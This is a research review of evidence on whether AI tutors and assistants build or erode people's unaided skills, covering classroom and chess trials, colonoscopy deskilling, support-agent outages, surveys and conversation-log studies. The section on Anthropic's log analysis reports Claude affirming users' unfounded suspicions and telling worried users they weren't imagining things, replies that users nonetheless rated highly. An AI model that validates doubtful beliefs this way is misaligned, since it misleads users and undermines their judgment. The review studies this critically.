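The best known of these trials is reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised maths with one of two tutors built on GPT-4, or with no AI. "GPT Base" worked like ordinary ChatGPT and answered whatever students asked. "GPT Tutor" was instructed to give hints but not the answer. According to the blog Live in the Future, the trial took up four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the maths curriculum. In each session, students practised and then took an exam without AI.

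During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the control group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. By the definitions used here, GPT Base replaced some of what students would have learned from practice, and GPT Tutor roughly preserved it.

These figures are percentages of the control group's grades, not percentage points. Since nobody can score above 100%, an improvement of 127% means that the control group averaged at most 44% in the practice sessions, and the GPT Base group at most 65%. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 therefore lost more than a third of the marks on average. Either many of them didn't copy its answers, or the answers were often wrong.

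GPT Tutor was less likely to mislead students because its instructions, unlike GPT Base's, contained the solution to each problem and teachers' hints about common mistakes. The trial therefore can't show how much of the difference between the tutors came from withholding answers and how much from having better information. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students with GPT Base did badly in the exam because they had copied instead of practising, but they may also have picked up wrong methods.

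It is also unclear why GPT Tutor's large advantage during practice disappeared in the exam. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them answers, but this seems unlikely because their practice grades more than doubled. Perhaps the hints led students through each problem so closely that they had little left to work out.

Li, Liu and Ye (2026) came closer to testing the instructions alone. *The Answer Machine*, a review of their paper *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, describes a randomised trial with 583 students on 12 analytics courses at Chinese universities. Students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, a guided version or a search engine, then took an exam on paper. The guided version was the same model with about 200 words of extra instructions to help students break problems down, to supply background knowledge,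 and not to give the final answer.

Students who used ordinary ChatGPT scored 7.1 points higher than the search-engine group during practice but 4.2 points lower in the exam. Students who used the guided version scored 9.2 points higher than the search-engine group in the exam and were still ahead weeks later. This is the strongest evidence in these trials that an assistant can improve people's unaided performance, and any company could make the same change to its own product.

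Some of the gain may come from extra practice time, though. Students spent 49% longer on each problem with the guided version than with ordinary ChatGPT. Among students with ordinary ChatGPT, those who spent longer on problems did no better in the exam, whereas each extra minute with the guided version was associated with about 4.3 more points. This suggests that time alone wasn't enough. But students chose how long to spend, and more determined students may have got more out of the guided version.

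Students also rated the guided version as more useful and said they preferred it, yet they used the ordinary one 12.9% more. If both had been available on the same screen, the guided version might have helped very little.

Two other studies suggest that complete answers can do harm beyond a single session. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 people studied either with an unrestricted chatbot or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower. The delay alone can't explain the lower score, because the essay-writing students in Contractor and Reyes's experiment kept most of their gain from ordinary chatbots for a week.

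The other study, *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), suggests that answers can do harm even when they don't come from an AI. It was a five-week physics trial with 121 high-school students. Low achievers who got AI-written hints about how to solve problems improved by 0.67 standard deviations, while mid-level students who got ordinary workbook answers declined by 0.54. Both figures are uncertain because splitting so few students by ability leaves small groups. But if the decline is real, a control group that works from an answer key may already be losing some of the benefit of practice, and an AI tutor could outperform it without being especially good.

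### A button that reveals the best move

For *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess club members a training app for 12 weeks. Keen players ought to be good at resisting shortcuts, since they train to win games without help. According to a blog post about the paper (Glessmer, 2026), the players had all trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn up to $150 in bonuses.

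The app let them play against a computer opponent matched to their level. In certain important positions, it alerted the player that there was a best move to find but didn't reveal it. After the player moved, the app either confirmed that they had found the best move or showed them what they had missed and explained why it mattered. One group, chosen at random, had only these alerts. The other also had a button that revealed the best move whenever they clicked it.

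After 12 weeks, players with only the alerts had improved by 64%, and players with the button by 30%. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an account by one of the researchers, says that the difference appeared when players took tests without AI. The difference persisted in tests weeks after the training ended, according to an interview with Hamsa Bastani in Knowledge at Wharton.

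*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the project's page, explains that both groups got the same automatic alerts and that the only difference between them was the answer button. Players with the button therefore got more help, in a form that gave the solution away, as well as more control over its timing. The trial shows that adding an answer button to a training app can cut learning by more than half, but it doesn't show that letting players choose when to get help caused the loss. To test that, the researchers would need a third group that was shown just as many moves, but at times set by the app.

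The trial was long enough to show a habit forming. Players with the button clicked it about five times per game in the first week and 11 by the twelfth. The button helped them play better in the training games at first, but players with only the alerts kept improving and eventually caught up. By then, players with the button needed the AI's moves to play as well as the others did with a few alerts.

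Players seem to have known what was happening. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the players with the button picked no tips at all, the most popular choice. This is a reason to be cautious about metacognitive feedback, since these players already knew how they were using the AI and clicked more anyway. Feedback after each problem, like that in the experiment by Maier and colleagues, is more specific and harder to ignore, but nobody has tested whether it still works after 12 weeks.

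Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made training feel less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain a little under half the gap, and the rest would have to come from learning less in each game.

The researchers traced the losses to clicks in positions that were difficult for the player but within their ability. Clicks in positions that were very easy or far beyond the player's ability made little difference. This fits the assistance dilemma, since a player loses nothing by being shown a move they already knew or could never have found. However, players decided when to click, so those who clicked most in the difficult but solvable positions may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their progress.

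No randomly chosen group trained without AI. The researchers did compare their players with club members outside the study, and Glessmer reports that both groups of players learned more. But the club members missed the training games and quizzes as well as the tips, and people who join a 12-week programme may be keener than people who don't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) mentions research in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with the computer acting only as an opponent. A fair control group would have played the same games without alerts or a button. Without one, the trial shows which design was better but not whether either was better than practice alone.

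The alerts also helped players by signalling that there was a winning move on the board, which they would have to suspect for themselves in a real game. Players still had to find the move. Those who received only the alerts improved a great deal on tests without them, so this kind of help doesn't seem to have made them dependent on it.

### Delaying help

After the chess trial, Knowledge at Wharton suggested making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or limiting how often they could ask, but the trial tested neither idea. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) tested a delay in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, and it didn't work as they expected. They compared two schedules of access to the same tutor, but their experiment lasted only one session, so it can't show what happens over weeks.

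In a laboratory in Berlin, 334 university students had 25 minutes to study a few pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text, another could also question an AI tutor from the start, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes. The tutor's answers drew on the textbook. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor, and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

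Students with the tutor from the beginning scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the text, while students who had to read first scored 0.13 higher, which could be chance. The difference of 0.21 between the two tutor groups went against Fischer and colleagues' prediction that reading first would help. It was not quite significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.066), though they call it significant in their abstract.

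Students who could use the tutor immediately read for almost six minutes on average before asking anything, then asked more as they went along. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the tutor appeared. Perhaps they had been stuck on something for several minutes and had read on without understanding it. They also had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, so the experiment can't separate the effect of waiting from the effect of having less help. The chess trial had a similar problem, except that there the group with more help did worse.

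The two results are less contradictory than they look. The chess button performed the task that players would later have to do alone, whereas the economics students had no exercises to hand over, only a text that the tutor could help them understand. The wait also required them to read rather than attempt a problem, so this experiment provides little evidence about designs that make people try a calculation before helping them.

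Students' opinions would have misled a designer here as well. On average, they thought people should read for about 15 to 17 minutes before using an AI tutor. Students who had to wait for the tutor enjoyed preparing for the test more, and felt more confident afterwards, than students who had only the text, but they hadn't clearly learned more.

The maths platform built by Oreopoulos and colleagues gives help in response to mistakes rather than elapsed time. Among students who needed three right answers in a row, the AI tutor's gain a week later was about three points, just short of statistical significance. But the control group was unusually well matched. It lacked only the AI, and had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions in the same 50-minute class.

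The AI group achieved this with less practice. Among students with the three-in-a-row requirement, those with AI attempted about 10 questions in the first exercise, and those without it attempted about 13. Practice fell by roughly as much among chess players with the button, who learned less. The maths students spent the time going through their own mistakes step by step, whereas the chess players had the app find moves for them and then played fewer games, which may explain the difference.

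Without the AI, the three-in-a-row rule led students to do 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, but only 1.2 more of their answers were right. Students therefore got most of the extra questions wrong and were then shown a worked solution, which may be why the rule alone didn't improve later scores.

Students could also ask this tutor for help before trying a question, but its help button worked very differently from the chess one. It showed two possible first steps, one of them based on a common misconception, and the student had to choose between them. The button then disappeared until the student had attempted two more questions. Students used it about twice in the first exercise. This design is a simple way to let people ask for help without letting them ask every time, though the researchers didn't test it separately from the rest of the tutor.

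Because they worked more slowly, students with AI had less time for the second exercise. The website was also slow on the first days of the trial, which would have hurt the AI group most, and the results looked better for students who had waited less. The students practiced for only one class period. A student who used the same tutor every day might learn to click through its questions without thinking, as the chess players learned to rely on their button.

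### A month of judging the news

Most of these tests measure whether people can solve a problem. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people can tell false items from true ones when nobody has flagged the false ones, which is closer to error correction.

Their 67 participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, they saw four pictures with headlines, two real news and two fake, and judged which were which. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone. The chatbot was based on GPT-4o and could search the web, and its task was to persuade people of the right verdict. The researchers had removed the items it got wrong.

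Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. But in the tests at the end of each session, accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Rani and colleagues conclude that people came to depend on the AI and got worse at detecting fake news.

The study can't establish that the chatbot caused the fall, because no group judged the news for a month without the chatbot, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers compared the same people over time, so the fall can't have come from putting weaker judges in one group. But it could have come from boredom with a task that took 40 minutes each time, or from harder items in the last session. In this report's terms, they measured *U* several times but never measured *C*. If people without the chatbot had also got 15 points worse, the chatbot would have done no harm.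 If practice had made them better, the harm would have been greater than 15 points.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting change, because people were fresh and hadn't used the chatbot for two weeks. It was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, with a plausible range from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The decline could therefore be due to chance, but a noticeable improvement is unlikely.

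Rani and colleagues think the fall was steeper at the end of sessions partly because people were tired or had just been relying on the AI, and that people partly recovered between sessions. This is possible, but the evidence for recovery is weak because the two falls differ by only 8.5 points, and each is uncertain by about 8.5 points in either direction.

The end-of-session fall in accuracy came almost entirely from fake items, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real news as well as more of the fake. They didn't become noticeably better at accepting real news, so they seem to have lost some ability to tell it from fake news.

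Participants had to give their own verdict before the chatbot responded, but this evidently wasn't enough to make them learn. The nutrition experiments by Gajos and Mamykina found the same when people answered before seeing a recommendation. There may also have been little for these participants to learn. When the researchers tested the chatbot on a small sample of items, it got all of them right with web search but only 43% without it. One participant said in week four that the AI had taught them to check whether other sites carried a story, which is good advice but doesn't help anyone recognize a fake from its picture and headline alone.

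The researchers also examined whether any of 21 kinds of conversational move were correlated with better judgment afterwards. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions were somewhat better at spotting fake items on their own (a correlation of 0.29), although they did no better during the conversation. But guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy at the start of sessions (0.46). People may have learned something lasting from the questions, or the chatbot may have asked more of them when people were already good at the task. With 21 kinds of move, some correlations would also appear by chance.

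### Comparing the designs

The table compares the six trials. An attempt counts as coming first only if people had to commit to their own answer before they could get help.

| Trial and design | Who controls the help | Attempt first? | Delay before the test | Control group | Unaided result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: GPT Base | Student | No | None | No AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues: GPT Tutor | Student, hints only | No | None | No AI | About the same |
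| Li, Liu and Ye: ordinary ChatGPT | Student | No | Exam after practice | Search engine | 4.2 points lower |
| Li, Liu and Ye: guided version | Student, no final answers | No | Exam after practice, then weeks | Search engine | 9.2 points higher |
| Chess: alerts only | App | Yes | End of training, then weeks | None chosen at random | Improved by 64% |
| Chess: alerts and button | App and player | No | End of training, then weeks | None chosen at random | Improved by 30% |
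| Fischer and colleagues: tutor from the start | Student | No | None | Textbook only | 0.34 SD higher |
| Fischer and colleagues: tutor after 10 minutes | Student, after the delay | No, only reading | None | Textbook only | 0.13 SD higher, could be chance |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues: AI with three-in-a-row rule | Mostly the software | Yes, apart from starting hints | One week | Same software and rule, no AI | 3 points higher, p = 0.065 |
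| Rani and colleagues: news chatbot | Chatbot | Yes | Minutes, or two weeks | None | 15.3 points below first session after a chat; 6.8 below before one, could be chance |

Students controlled the help in both the trial with the largest clear loss and the trial with the largest clear gain, so control can't be the most important factor. The kind of help the assistant would give seems to matter more. GPT Base, ordinary ChatGPT and the chess button could all do the exact task people later had to do alone, and each left people worse off than the alternative in its trial. Where the assistant withheld the answer, or there was no answer to give, people did about as well as the comparison group or better.

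In the news study, the chatbot gave people the verdict, and their accuracy fell. Because the study had no control group, it can't show whether the chatbot caused the decline. It would be a mistake to count it as another trial in which people did worse after using AI than after practice alone.

The control groups also differed. Some students could look up explanations with a search engine, some had only a textbook, and those on the maths platform saw a full worked solution after each mistake. An assistant that beats a textbook might not beat worked solutions. The 3-point gain on the maths platform is the smallest in the table, but it was measured against the alternative that is hardest to beat.

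### Who keeps the benefit

These trials disagree about whether an assistant helps people more if they already know the subject. In Li, Liu and Ye's trial, the guided version helped students more if they were already familiar with the course. A tutor that withholds the answer leaves the last steps to the student, who can't complete them without knowing the basics. *When the Scaffold Stays On* describes a similar pattern in a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts they wrote with it, but in a later task without AI, only the senior lawyers did better than the control group.

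In the Berlin experiment, by contrast, the tutor seemed to help students more if they had scored lower on an earlier test, and the AI-written physics hints also helped low achievers. Fischer and colleagues warn that their comparisons between types of student are only suggestive because the groups were small. But the results make sense if weaker students gain most when the assistant explains what they don't understand, and stronger students when it leaves them work they can do.

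Strong and weak chess players both overused the button. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the trial also learned less with the button than without it, though the loss was smaller for them. An assistant that adjusts its help only to the user's skill would therefore address only part of the problem.

Ordinary courses show less dramatic effects than most of these experiments. *Allowing Generative AI in Class* compared two sections of an economics course over a semester. One section could use AI, with training, and the other could not but got equivalent study advice. Their scores in supervised exams showed no detectable difference. But the sections had 29 and 28 students, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. Among the tutor effects in the table, none that researchers reported in standard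 deviations was that large.

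## Evidence from assistants in everyday use

The people in these trials mostly did tasks set by researchers. Workplace records and conversation logs show how people use AI for their own purposes, but seldom include a fair comparison group or a period when the AI was unavailable. In two cases, bowel examinations and customer support, people regularly or occasionally had to work without the AI.

### Doctors on days without AI

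In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools analyse the video and mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors who used it regularly also had days without it.

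In the three months before the AI tool arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The plausible range for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues think that doctors who get used to the tool may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

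The doctors had to notice growths that nobody had pointed out, so the study tests the first step of error correction better than most. But it compares the same centres before and after they introduced AI, with no control group of similar centres that carried on without it. Something else that changed that winter could therefore have caused the fall.

The workload also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to examine more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the extra patients may have had fewer growths to find. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients.

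The fall in detection without AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI switched on (25.3%) than before it was introduced, a difference that could be due to chance. In randomised trials, such tools have raised detection by about eight percentage points. Detection could have fallen both with and without AI because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had started to look less carefully all the time.

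Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing AI with no AI may exaggerate how much the tool helps. Doctors in the no-AI group often use it on other days, which may make them worse at working alone.

Detection fell most at the two centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand. This could be regression to the mean, since a centre that does unusually well for three months will probably do less well in the next three. But detection fell at all four centres, which regression to the mean explains less easily.

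A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 examinations, the researchers counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The rates in the table aren't comparable between countries because the Polish study counted adenomas of any size.

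| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the change was plausibly anywhere from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. A loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The tool didn't help these doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

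The less experienced doctors did better with the tool. After they lost it, they did no better than at the start, once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. About a year and a half passed between the first and last phases, and the doctors might have improved in that time without AI. The trial had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show whether the tool preserved their skill or replaced some of what they would have learned. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

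Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree because they tested people at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the tool. That would do little to help most users of an assistant, who go without it only now and then. AI may also not have caused the fall seen in the Polish study. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

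### Support agents during outages

Customer-support agents seem to have kept some of what they gained from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) analysed records from 5,172 agents who answered questions about business software by text chat. An assistant built on GPT-3 read each conversation and suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. Agents solved 15% more problems per hour with the assistant.

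The assistant sometimes stopped working for a few minutes or hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the largest of these outages to see how agents worked without it.

During outages, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they first got the assistant. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, while those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. This growth looks like learning, because the benefit of having suggestions on the screen appeared at once and then stayed about the same.

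When the assistant was working, chats were only 10% to 15% shorter. The difference from the outage figures probably arose because outages were rare, which makes those figures imprecise, or because customers happened to ask easier questions during outages, rather than because agents were faster without the assistant.

Agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely in their first month were faster during outages, but agents who had mostly ignored them were not. Easier questions alone would not explain this difference, because they should have made both groups faster. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. The agents who followed suggestions may also have already been more eager to learn.

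The researchers could measure only speed during outages. A chat may be short because the agent found the problem quickly or because the customer gave up, so the records can't show whether agents had become better at noticing and fixing a wrong diagnosis.

The best agents also showed a sign of overreliance. Their conversations got slightly worse with the assistant, yet they followed more of its suggestions over time. They may not have noticed the difference, or may have accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one.

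Agents seemed to gain and the Polish doctors didn't, but the evidence in both cases is too weak to be sure the difference is real. If it is, the nature of the two jobs could explain it. An agent who reads a good reply can use it again with another customer and usually finds out within a minute whether it worked, whereas a doctor who misses a growth on a day without AI may never find out.

### What people report about their own thinking

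Surveys cover a much wider range of work. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with generative AI. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated whether six kinds of thinking, such as analysing a problem or evaluating an answer, took more or less effort than they would have without AI.

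People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Most of their critical thinking was about the quality of the work: setting a goal, improving the request, and checking the reply against other sources or what they already knew. They said the obstacles included lack of time and not knowing enough about a subject to improve the AI's answer.

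*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) surveyed 299 students about their habits in science and technology courses. The quarter of students who used AI most reported the least reflection, critical thinking, and need to understand what they were studying. AI use predicted the need to understand only modestly, and the researchers note that lasting differences between students, such as how curious they are, also matter.

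Neither survey tested what people could do. Someone who reports less effort may be thinking less carefully, but they may also have handed over the dull part of a task or become skilled enough to find the task easy. For example, a lawyer who no longer proofreads her own letters puts less thought into punctuation, but her legal judgment may be unchanged.

People also find it hard to observe their own thinking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, so they asked about visible signs of critical thinking, such as checking a source. Participants still had to remember what they did and guess how hard the task would have been without AI. Such impressions can be wrong, as they were for the postal workers who learned more from spaced practice but felt they were falling behind.

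The direction of causation is also unclear. Students who use AI heavily may stop reflecting, or students who never reflected much may be more likely to use it heavily. A single survey would show the same pattern in both cases. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would at least have to follow the same students over time, and preferably vary how much AI they used.

### What conversation logs count

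AI companies can analyse conversations to learn what people do with assistants, instead of asking them. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic used its own models to sort conversations with its assistant, Claude, in a way meant to protect users' privacy.

The larger study looked for conversations that could leave users worse off in their beliefs, values or actions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They counted three kinds of risk:

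- **Distorted beliefs:** for example, Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that relatives are spying on them.
- **Distorted values:** a user asks Claude to decide what is right, or whether someone is a good person.
- **Distorted actions:** Claude writes a message to a user's partner, and the user seems to send it unchanged.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of software conversations, which accounted for around 40% of use.

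When users' beliefs were at risk, Claude more often agreed with something the user already thought than invented something new. Error correction failed at the first step in these cases, because Claude gave the user no reason to question a doubtful belief. Some users asked whether they were imagining things, and Claude told them they weren't.

These are mostly counts of risk rather than harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had taken a regretted or misguided action in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message may never come back to say so. The models that sorted the conversations also made mistakes, although their ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

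Sharma and colleagues didn't design their study to measure skill. They define disempowerment by what happens to a person rather than what the person can do. Someone who lets Claude write a letter that misstates their views has been disempowered on that occasion, even if they could have written a better one. By the same definition, forgetting how to navigate by the stars because you have GPS is a loss of skill but not of power. The researchers also analysed each conversation separately, so the study can't show whether the same person became more dependent over time.

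The second study, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), comes closer to measuring how users check AI answers. It counts how often 11 behaviours that the company associates with using AI well appear in 9,830 conversations from January 2026. Three of them involve questioning Claude's answers: asking it to explain its reasoning, checking a fact, and pointing out that it lacks relevant information.

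When Claude produced something like a document or a program, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing information, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. Yet they gave more instructions and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal. People may be less inclined to doubt work that looks finished, but as Anthropic notes, they may also have checked it elsewhere, for instance by running the program.

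Users who kept refining the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who didn't. Anthropic sensibly recommends treating the first reply as a starting point, but this figure doesn't show that doing so makes people more critical. Longer conversations give users more chances to do anything, including question Claude, and people who care about a task may both refine the work and question it.

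Counting how often people questioned Claude also doesn't measure how well they could tell its right replies from its wrong ones, because the study didn't record which replies were correct. A user who challenged every reply would score well on this index but, by the formula for joint accuracy, could still make the answers worse.

In a separate report on how people use Claude at work, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response. These findings describe performance with Claude's help. People who get poor results may also stop using Claude, which would make the remaining users more successful as a group. None of the three Anthropic studies tested users without the AI. Another Anthropic experiment, with software developers, did so, but only in a short session.

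### Study modes

A user who wants practice rather than answers can choose a study mode. ChatGPT's version is the ordinary model with extra instructions to break a task into steps, check that the user understands, and give guided practice. OpenAI wrote these instructions with teachers, scientists and education specialists, and says the mode asks guiding questions suited to the user's goal and skill level. Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode take a similar approach.

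All three companies introduced these modes in 2025 as options alongside the ordinary assistant, so users who tire of the questions can go back to asking for the answer. This avoids imposing friction on people who don't want it, but it leaves the modes with the same weakness as the guided ChatGPT in Li, Liu and Ye's trial, which students said they preferred but used less than the ordinary version.

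OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports results from one trial of the company's study mode, with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode, in sessions meant to last 40 minutes. The control group used ordinary online resources such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries.

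In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group. If the control group averaged 60 out of 100, for example, the students with study mode would have averaged about 69. In neuroscience, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, which may partly be because technical problems reduced some students' study time.

OpenAI compared everyone who was offered study mode, including students who hardly used it, with everyone who wasn't. This is a fair way to estimate the effect of a college offering the tool, and it avoids comparing keen students with reluctant ones. But the trial had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the questions and guided practice helped, or whether students would have learned as much from a chatbot that just explained the material, as the students at Middlebury College did.

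The nearest evidence for the other two modes comes from related systems such as Google's LearnLM, but human supervisors checked LearnLM's messages in the British trial. Students using Guided Learning at home have no supervisor to notice when they get frustrated.

OpenAI concluded from its trial that exam scores weren't enough, and that it needed to know whether gains and good study habits last. With the University of Tartu and a research group at Stanford, it developed the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite. Some tools in the suite label conversations for signs of learning, including error correction, and track how the same student's behaviour changes. Others use established tests to measure students' abilities, such as critical thinking and memory, before, during and after a period of access to ChatGPT.

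The tests are more promising for judging unaided performance. A student who corrects more errors in conversation may have become more careful, or the assistant may have pointed out more errors. If students took the later tests without help, and a comparison group took them too, the scores could show what the students had learned to do alone. In March 2026, OpenAI said that a study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 was under way, but it had no results to report.

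*OpenAI says AI is good for learning*, a Durham University blog post, expresses suspicion of OpenAI for inventing its own measure after getting mixed results. Caution is warranted, especially about the scores that OpenAI's own models assign to ChatGPT conversations. The suspicion applies less to the established tests, which other organisations developed, and OpenAI did publish the disappointing neuroscience result. The company also calls existing research on AI and learning "early and mixed", according to SCALE Initiative's *OpenAI launches Learning Lab to build evidence base for AI in education*.

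### What users reward

A company can find out within seconds whether a user liked a reply, but it has to test the user later to find out whether they learned anything. This makes it much easier to improve an assistant's popularity than its effect on people's skills.

User ratings can't reveal errors that users don't notice. In Anthropic's data, Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had adopted value judgments or taken actions that went against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

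Companies often train assistants with a preference model that predicts which reply people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented requests designed to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment. Picking the replies it scored highest didn't make this behaviour much more or less common. So training on these preferences might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't solve it.

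Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want their assistants to do more than win users' approval. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts that people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse if they thought about it. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but Claude should take a different approach if they have said they want to improve. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to help users rather than flatter them or always agree.

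Under Anthropic's rule, Claude would normally give the café owner her £200 straight away, but would ask her a question about £192 if she had said she wanted to understand percentages. Like an optional learning mode, this could miss people who don't realise they need practice, unless Claude can work that out from the conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally ask users about how they use the assistant, which might identify some of these people.

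## How a deployed assistant could be tested

Unlike most researchers, a company that runs an AI assistant has a huge number of users and controls which version each of them gets. It usually doesn't measure what those users can do alone, but a product team could add such a measure. An outside auditor could follow much of the same plan by recruiting people and giving them the same model with different instructions, as Li, Liu and Ye did with ordinary and guided ChatGPT.

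### Making a fair comparison

The most reliable method is to assign users to versions of the assistant at random. Each person should keep one version for the whole study, because a habit learned in one conversation carries over to the next. Researchers should then compare everyone by the version they were given, including people who hardly used it, because dropping those people would undo the random assignment.

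The team also needs a no-AI control group, and people are increasingly unwilling to join one. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid software developers to do some of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. METR concluded that its data did not reliably show how much AI speeds developers up.

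A team can reduce this problem by withholding AI only during short practice sessions, or by giving the control group a very limited assistant. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues used a chatbot that couldn't see people's code and offered only generic snippets of up to five lines. People with a weak assistant may be less tempted to open a stronger one, but they are still practising with AI.

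If the team doesn't want to restrict anyone, it can invite a random selection of users to try a study mode, then compare everyone invited with everyone else. But most people ignore invitations. Suppose the invitation gets an extra 20% of people to use the mode, and the mode raises their scores by 0.20 standard deviations. The average for the whole invited group rises by only 0.04, and detecting that takes 25 times as many people as detecting a rise of 0.20. The invitation could also make people try harder, whichever mode they use.

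A similar test would vary the price of help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* describes an experiment that randomly made AI help cheap or expensive. People's rate of earning rewards rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaces practice, but there is only weak evidence that people improved less with cheap help than without AI, or that the price affected how often they asked for help.

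Outages can act as unplanned removal tests, but they may not show what users can do without AI, because users can switch to another assistant or postpone the work until theirs is back. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, counted 709 disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at 17 AI companies from January 2025 to October 2026, but the registry can't show whether users switched. Some people do seem to wait. Wu studied accounts that run automated trading programs on the Ethereum blockchain. The number releasing new programs fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour outage and rebounded on the third day after it.

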